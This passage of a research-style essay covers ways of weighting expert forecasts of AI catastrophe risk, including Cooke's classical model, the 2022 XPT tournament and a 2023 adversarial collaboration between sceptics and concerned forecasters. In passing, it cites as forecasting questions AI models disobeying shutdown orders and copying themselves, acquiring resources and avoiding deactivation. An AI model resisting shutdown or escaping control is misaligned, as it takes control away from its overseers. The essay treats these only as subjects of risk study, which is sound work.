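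I = 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45) ≈ 0.51

Multiplying by 2N, or 40, gives about 20.4, which corresponds to a score of about 0.0001. Half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 percent of them, which is very unlikely to be bad luck.

Calibration isn't enough, because an expert can avoid a terrible score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore measures how concentrated the expert's answers are:

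Information = Σ p ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the plausible range that each of the expert's intervals covers. The plausible range usually runs from the lowest to the highest answer on the panel, plus 10 percent at each end. If the plausible range is 0 to 100 percent, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions.

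An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score if the calibration score reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. The table applies a cutoff of 0.05 to the two experts above and to an overcautious colleague whose ranges contained all 20 true values. The information scores are invented.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
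|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 88% |
| Overcautious | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 12% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.2 | 0.0002 | 0 |

The overconfident expert would have had almost no weight even without the cutoff. Information scores typically vary by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

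Analysts can also choose a cutoff other than 0.05 by trying each expert's calibration score and keeping the one that gives the combined answer the highest product of calibration and information. Sometimes this leaves one expert with all the weight. Experts with zero weight still have some influence, because their answers help set the plausible range.

Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead would be a mistake, because it can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. For example, if one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6. On the Salmonella question, the true value was 200 and the average of the experts' medians was 533. The median of the combined distribution was close to the true value, with or without performance weights.

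### Do the weights help?

Experts often do badly on these tests. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73 percent had a calibration score below 0.05, according to Hanea and Nane. Combined distributions did much better, with fewer than 7 percent of 222 scoring that low. But a third of those combinations gave every expert equal weight, so this doesn't show that unequal weights are better.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two approaches in 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights did better in all but one when the same calibration questions were used to set and test the weights. This proves little, because the experts given more weight may just have been lucky on those questions. An earlier critic, Clemen, held back one question at a time and tested the weights on it. Performance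 weights did better in nine of the 14 studies Clemen examined, which could easily be chance.

Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 percent of each study's calibration questions, tested them on the other 20 percent, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods did not really differ, the probability of a result at least that good would be about 0.001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

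The product can hide a loss of calibration. On questions that had not helped set the weights, the performance-weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but they did better overall because their ranges were narrower. The loss is modest, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5. But someone planning for a catastrophe may care more about avoiding surprises than about having a narrow range, which would make the product the wrong measure for them.

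Performance weights also improve single best guesses, but asking experts for ranges seems to matter more. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted combination of their distributions, and 1.65 times as large as those from a performance-weighted one. Performance weighting therefore reduced the typical error by only about another 12 percent, and the weights were apparently tested on the same questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke cite better evidence from a separate analysis of older studies. Across 75 million predictions for questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74 percent of the time.

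Cooke and colleagues also tested the objection that some experts score better than others only by luck. They repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences between experts, the shuffled panels would have looked much like the real ones. But members of the real panels differed much more, and the chance of this happening by luck was at most about one in a million. So some experts are better than others, at least within one set of questions. The test can't show that the same people would do better on a different kind of question.

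Cooke co-wrote most of this research, though the data are public. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the model to forecasts of 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching. Some of the 58 experts did better than their group's average, but nobody could have identified them from their credentials, which is a good argument for testing people. The team concluded that performance weights can improve a group's estimates but are not guaranteed to, so decision-makers have to judge whether the extra work is worthwhile.

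Differences in calibration scores can also be misleading. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that one of them chose four medians that turned out to be exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, which upset the balance between the two middle intervals. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores well above 0.05. But the weights are proportional to those scores, so the expert with the four exact medians would get about half as much weight as the other.

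### Finding relevant questions

The classical model assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane therefore prefer calibration questions that ask for predictions in the same field. If the target is the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, a good calibration question asks about recent vaccination figures that an official report will publish next month. Questions about the past or about a neighbouring field are less desirable, and questions about a neighbouring field's past are a last resort. The analyst should use at least 15 calibration questions, in the same format as the target questions, and they shouldn't test memory.

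Relevance may matter less than this advice implies, but the evidence is mixed. In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) found that weights based on relevant questions performed about as well as weights based on questions outside the experts' field. Overall, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information, but not on calibration alone. Experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and their performance on the questions used to set the weights did not accurately predict their performance on new questions outside their field. The researchers advise analysts who can't find relevant questions to use equal weights and improve the judgments in other ways.

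Every candidate for AI catastrophe has a serious weakness.

| Possible calibration question | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on an AI benchmark next year | Resolves quickly | Tests knowledge of AI progress, not of harm |
| Losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks next year | Concerns actual harm | Analysts may disagree about which attacks to count |
| How often a new model disobeys a shutdown order in an unpublished test | Close to loss of control | Later systems may behave differently |
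| Deaths in past pandemics or industrial disasters | Concerns large-scale harm | Experts may know the answers, and AI plays no part |

Questions about AI benchmarks are the easiest to write. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports its LEAP panel's forecasts from late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of a recent set. The institute wants to identify who forecasts most accurately on questions like this and see what those people believe about other topics.

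Twenty such questions wouldn't provide 20 independent tests, because one unexpectedly good AI model could beat the forecasts on most of them. The chi-square calculation assumes independence. If the 20 questions provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the expert whose true values fell 5, 5, 5 and 5 across the four intervals would score about 0.16 instead of 0.0001 and pass the cutoff.

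Calibration also seems to vary between topics within AI. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, forecasters could give ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. Their ranges contained it 70 to 87 percent of the time for each of five benchmarks, but only 58 percent of the time for AI companies' revenue. If calibration differs this much between benchmark scores and revenue, good calibration on either is weak evidence of good calibration on extinction.

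Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters on when AGI will arrive. They also warn that good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. AI systems have not removed this difficulty. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of question.

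### Accuracy on AI progress and views on extinction

The XPT provides the most direct evidence on whether short-term accuracy can show whose views on extinction to trust. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

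Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
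| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Newer evidence supports this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

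Experts were right to expect faster progress in AI than superforecasters did, but this may not mean that their higher estimates of extinction risk deserve more weight. Experts also expected more progress in green technology, where they were wrong. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air was 60 times the true figure, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Specialists may generally expect fast progress in their own field, and that expectation happened to be right in AI. Over all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

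Todd's findings illustrate another danger. Weighting people only by how accurately they forecast AI progress might give company leaders a great deal of influence over the estimate of extinction risk. They may know better than anyone how quickly their products will improve, but that doesn't mean they know whether people can keep control of those products.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between individual tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. If that holds generally, weighting by short-term accuracy would change a combined estimate of extinction risk only by chance. It could also make the estimate less stable, because a few people would have most of the weight.

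Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, so the overall scores may hide a relationship between views on extinction and accuracy on AI in particular. But Epoch AI's survey, which was mostly about AI, found little sign of a similar relationship. People who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

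More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. In 2030, researchers can check whether the people who were most accurate over three years were also the most accurate over eight. A strong relationship would be a reason to trust short-term tests more, though 2100 would still be 70 years away.

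### Why one event needs a different test

Even with a perfect set of calibration questions, percentiles would not suit a yes-or-no event such as extinction by 2100, because they describe quantities that can take many values, such as the number of contaminated beef samples. An expert could give a range for the probability of extinction, but as with IDEA, no observation could show whether that range was right, so the analyst could not score it.

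Turning the event into a quantity doesn't help much. Most experts might answer 0 for all three percentiles if asked how many global catastrophes AI will cause by 2050, but the model requires three different numbers. Hanea and Nane describe similar trouble with counts of diseased coral reefs. Experts could instead estimate the number of deaths caused by AI, which has a much wider range, but any outcome with a probability below 5 percent can lie entirely above the 95th percentile. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1 percent chance could therefore give the same three numbers as someone who gives it 4 percent. An analyst could ask for the 99.9th percentile, but would need about a thousand calibration questions to expect one true value above it.

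Cooke proposed a version of the model for the probabilities of events. Hanea and Nane report that few studies have used this version, that the standard software doesn't include it, and that it needs many more calibration questions. They also warn against using questions about quantities to weight experts' answers about events.

Low probabilities make the shortage of questions worse. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 independent events a 5 percent chance and another gives each of them 0.1 percent. If the first expert is right, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second expert will look better. The analyst would need about 60 events for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Experts disagree by at least this much about the probability of AI catastrophe, and few events resemble such a catastrophe.

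The Brier score can grade forecasts of single events, but Hemming and colleagues note that nobody has developed it into a formal weighting scheme. Philip Tetlock's group used track records more simply, by selecting a small number of superforecasters from more than 3,000 people. This method avoids the problem with percentiles, but it still assumes that skill on short-term questions carries over to questions about extinction.

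The classical model is better suited to estimating the quantities in a risk model, such as the number of cyberattackers or the damage from each attack. Past incidents could supply calibration questions in the same format. Such questions might also have helped explain some odd answers from the cybersecurity panel in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One expert, apparently overlooking the starting value for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same estimates whether the hypothetical AI could do only easy tasks or harder ones too. The team checked whether experts whose answers were further from the consensus also gave wider ranges. This measures whether experts recognise that they disagree with the group, but it can't identify an expert who is right when the group is wrong. Calibration questions about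 ordinary cybercrime could help identify such an expert. Analysts could keep equal weights for any step in the model that has no relevant test.

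## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

Some experts put the risk from AI at 20 percent and others at 0.1 percent. Even if no test can show whether one group deserves more weight than the other, researchers can still study what they disagree about. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design a test of their dispute. They agree in advance on the question, the definitions and the evidence that would change each side's mind, often with a neutral organiser to hold them to the agreement.

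The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration", according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock have since developed the method, largely for disputes between scientists. Each side has to show that it can describe the other's view without caricature. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, write that the method promises to break deadlocked debates. A scientist who helped design a test can less easily call it unfair when she dislikes the result.

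The need to agree on a test can also weaken it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness. Researchers wanted experiments about which every theory made a prediction, but experiments chosen this way can end up testing something peripheral to the theories. People who disagree about AI in 2100 face a similar difficulty because they can only check their predictions against much earlier events.

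### The tournament of 2022

The XPT brought opponents together, but its organisers chose the questions. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. They started with individual forecasts, then revised these and their written reasons in teams over four stages. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for volunteers, described teams that would combine superforecasters with specialists. The organisers paid bonuses for reasons that persuaded other people.

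The XPT's organizers also wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider ordinary forecasting tournaments badly suited to existential risk partly for this reason. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

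Suppose two teams estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, and each team's score is the squared difference between its answer and the other team's median, with lower scores being better. If the second team's median is 3 percent, the first team scores 0.0001 for answering 2 percent and 0.0049 for answering 10 percent. Neither team knows what the other will answer, but *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each expects the other to try hard to find the right answer, its best prediction of the other's median is its own best estimate of the truth.

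The same rule can reward a team for repeating another team's mistake. If the first team believes the answer is 2 percent but expects the second to copy a famous estimate of 10 percent, the first team should answer 10 percent to earn the reward.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) compared the method with ordinary scoring on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters scored on predicting one another's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people take care, but weaker evidence that it produces accurate forecasts about extinction, where forecasters get no feedback and could all share an error for decades.

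The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could arise even if the low estimates are no more reliable, because people often assume that others think as they do, and most of the tournament's estimates were low. Someone with a low estimate could therefore predict the median well without knowing anything extra about AI. In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how much long-term risk other people saw, which fits this explanation.

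The table below shows the final medians for 2100. The AI rows use forecasts from the AI experts, and the other rows use forecasts from experts in all the fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
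| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |

These rows are easy to confuse. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled the gap on extinction from AI as 6 percent versus 1 percent, which are the figures for extinction from all causes.

#### Few changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for persuasion. Some blamed the format. One told readers of the institute's announcement that comment threads were inadequate for such complex topics, and that he kept wanting to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought the discussion covered too many questions and mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks.

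About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Because that movement focuses on AI risk, some of the gap between the groups' forecasts may come from recruitment rather than expertise, though the institute's figures don't show how much. Experts were also far more likely to drop out (51 percent, against 19 percent of superforecasters). One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments about extinction. Nobody has tested that, but with about half the experts gone, the effect could be large.

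### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI below 1 percent and had explained their reasons well. They wanted 11 people for the concerned side who were likely to give an existential catastrophe more than 10 percent. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists.

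The design addressed several complaints about the XPT. Sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays beforehand, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both sides argued on a forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

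The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
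|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Debate may have contributed little to this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited policy responses. Only one gave a reason resembling an argument from the other side, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their mean moved away from the concerned group's, although their median moved slightly closer.

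Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Everyone made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each answer would change one person's estimate on average, and how much it would narrow the gap between each of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

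The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. For the median pair, this question would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

### Agreeing on a crux and staying apart

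The small size of that effect is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent person's estimate follows the usual formula for conditional estimates, with U for an existential catastrophe and c for the crux:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

P(U|c) is the probability of catastrophe if the crux happens. The first two people below are invented. Yael and Blake are aliases for a real pair from the study, and their answers are about the METR question.

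| Person | P(c) | P(U\|c) | P(U\|not c) | P(U) today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Ben | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |

Ana and Ben agree that the METR finding would be bad news, and they agree on how likely it is. Today they are 19.7 percentage points apart. If METR makes the finding, they will be 39 points apart, and if it doesn't, 14.9. The average gap after the crux resolves is

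0.2 × 39 + 0.8 × 14.9 = 19.7

So they expect to disagree exactly as much as they do now. Other numbers would not have made them expect to disagree less. A consistent person can't expect evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average, because she would already have adjusted it. So if two people give a crux the same probability, the average gap between their estimates after it resolves, in percentage points, can't be smaller than the gap today.

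A crux works best when people disagree about whether it will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both would put it at 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1 percent if it didn't. Alice thinks such growth has a 1 percent chance of happening, while Bob thinks it has a 44 percent chance. By 2030 they will almost completely agree about the risk of extinction, whether or not the growth happens.

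Yael and Blake are much closer to Ana and Ben. They are 22.7 points apart today. A positive finding would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative one would narrow it to 19.2. To average the two results, Rosenberg and colleagues give the finding a compromise probability of 22 percent, the geometric mean of the pair's odds. With the rounded figures above, the average gap is 21.7 points. (They report 21.48, possibly because their 5 percent comes from a logarithmic measure.)

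Even that one-point improvement depends on whose probability one uses. The average gap falls to 20.9 points with Blake's 15 percent but stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5 percent.

A very low estimate also limits how far a person can expect to move. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that their estimate will ever exceed 1 percent. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, after the METR finding, but gave that finding only a 1 percent chance of occurring. Both groups would treat the finding as important evidence, but it would do little on average to bring them together.

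Some cruxes were likely to move people further apart. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of existential catastrophe had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, would lower an estimate of 30 percent to 15 percent if they did, and raise it to about 34 percent if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was one in a billion, wouldn't change it either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to say this, so the gap between Riley and Claire would probably widen.

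Several popular talking points had no effect on the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year and whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems. Poor wording may explain why some questions had no effect. For example, both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered a great deal, yet a question about four published demonstrations of it changed nothing. One participant said his answers depended so heavily on who would judge the demonstrations that his forecast was "essentially meaningless". Several other definitions confused a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Better questions might have closed more of the gap between the groups.

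### Why the disagreement lasted

Misunderstanding is the most hopeful explanation for the lasting disagreement, since more discussion could resolve it. This explanation was plausible for the tournament. McCluskey admitted that he had half forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and that he was unprepared to argue with them. It is less plausible for the follow-up study, where each side's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and someone can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. But Karger said in his interview that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when up to 100 hours had not.

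#### Different starting points

Two rational people can share all their evidence and still disagree if they began with different assumptions. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same starting probabilities can't disagree once each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that assuming identical starting probabilities is a problem in practice.

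The two groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. If a panel chosen by the concerned group accepted a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, that group's median estimate would fall to 2 percent, while the sceptics' median would stay the same.

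The tournament offers some evidence that the disagreement extends beyond AI. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. The institute says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but it measured the gap in percentage points. The ratios are almost the same. The experts' estimate for extinction from nuclear war was 7.4 times the superforecasters' (0.55 percent against 0.074 percent), and their estimate for AI was 7.9 times as high. This could mean that the experts see the world as more fragile, or that people who specialise in a danger tend to rate it highly.

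The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Yet both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also close. The concerned group gave a median 40 percent chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

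Karger takes this to mean that much of the dispute is about when AI becomes dangerous. That may be right, but the thousand-year question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period. It added a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being, neither of which counted as an existential catastrophe. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask about the broader set of outcomes by 2100 and about extinction alone over a thousand years.

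#### Small numbers and large ones

The groups may also use small probabilities differently. The public's answers changed greatly when the institute switched from percentages to "1 in X", so a sceptic who answers 0.1 percent may partly mean "very unlikely". One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die.

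The groups' medians for that last outcome were 1 and 32 percent. Their medians for existential catastrophe began at 0.1 and 25 percent, so the groups are much closer on the last outcome when compared by ratio, but further apart in percentage points. Differences in how the groups use numbers can't fully explain their disagreement, though, because they wouldn't put the groups' dates for AI's dominance 405 years apart.

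#### Loyalty, bias and weak arguments

Social identity could produce the same stubbornness. Each group's most informative crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' crux was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more, and the concerned group's was whether the five alignment researchers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. That would be reasonable, but their data can't rule out that participants would simply defer to them. One XPT participant suspected that strong team identities had made people more tribal.

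Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2025 article that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could soon embarrass them. They point out that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Their theory predicts this pattern, but someone who sincerely expects AI to stay fairly harmless for some years and then become very dangerous would make the same forecasts, so the pattern is weak evidence against the proponents.

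The simplest possible explanation is that the arguments weren't good enough. Sceptics complained of long chains of theory without real examples, and if those arguments were weak, the sceptics were right not to change their minds. But their own arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, did little to reassure the concerned group, which replied that past frequencies are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology. Since neither side persuaded the other, we can't tell from the failure whose arguments were weak. We can't tell from the groups' records so far either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found them almost equally accurate on short-term questions.

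Different starting assumptions explain more of the evidence than the alternatives do, including the pattern across nuclear and biological risks. But "worldview" is partly a name for the disagreement left unexplained by misunderstanding and short-term forecasts. The explanation would be stronger if researchers measured people's general assumptions first and then used them to predict their estimates of AI risk.

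### Results without agreement

Adversarial collaborations between scientists seldom end with one side conceding. When Isch and colleagues surveyed past participants, about 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent said it was complicated. According to Isch and colleagues, some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds, which is a useful result even though neither side conceded.

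The AI study gives someone who wants to persuade sceptics reason to work on demonstrations of dangerous behaviour instead of more theory, and it suggests that citing economic growth as a warning sign will probably move neither side. It also found that the two sides agree more than their estimates of 0.12 and 20 percent suggest. The tournament had already found similar agreement about priorities. When the organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

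The institute also looked for cruxes in a related project, and Rosenberg and colleagues considered suggestions from it for their own study. For that project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about events that would change their views on AI risk. These were on average nine times as informative as comparison questions from forecasting platforms. That result doesn't show whether the questions would bring opponents closer together, because a question can be very informative to one person without narrowing a disagreement, as the alignment researchers' question was to Riley.

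The participants in the 2023 study also recorded what they would conclude from each result. In 2030, researchers can tell Yael and Blake what METR found and see whether the two change their estimates as they said they would.
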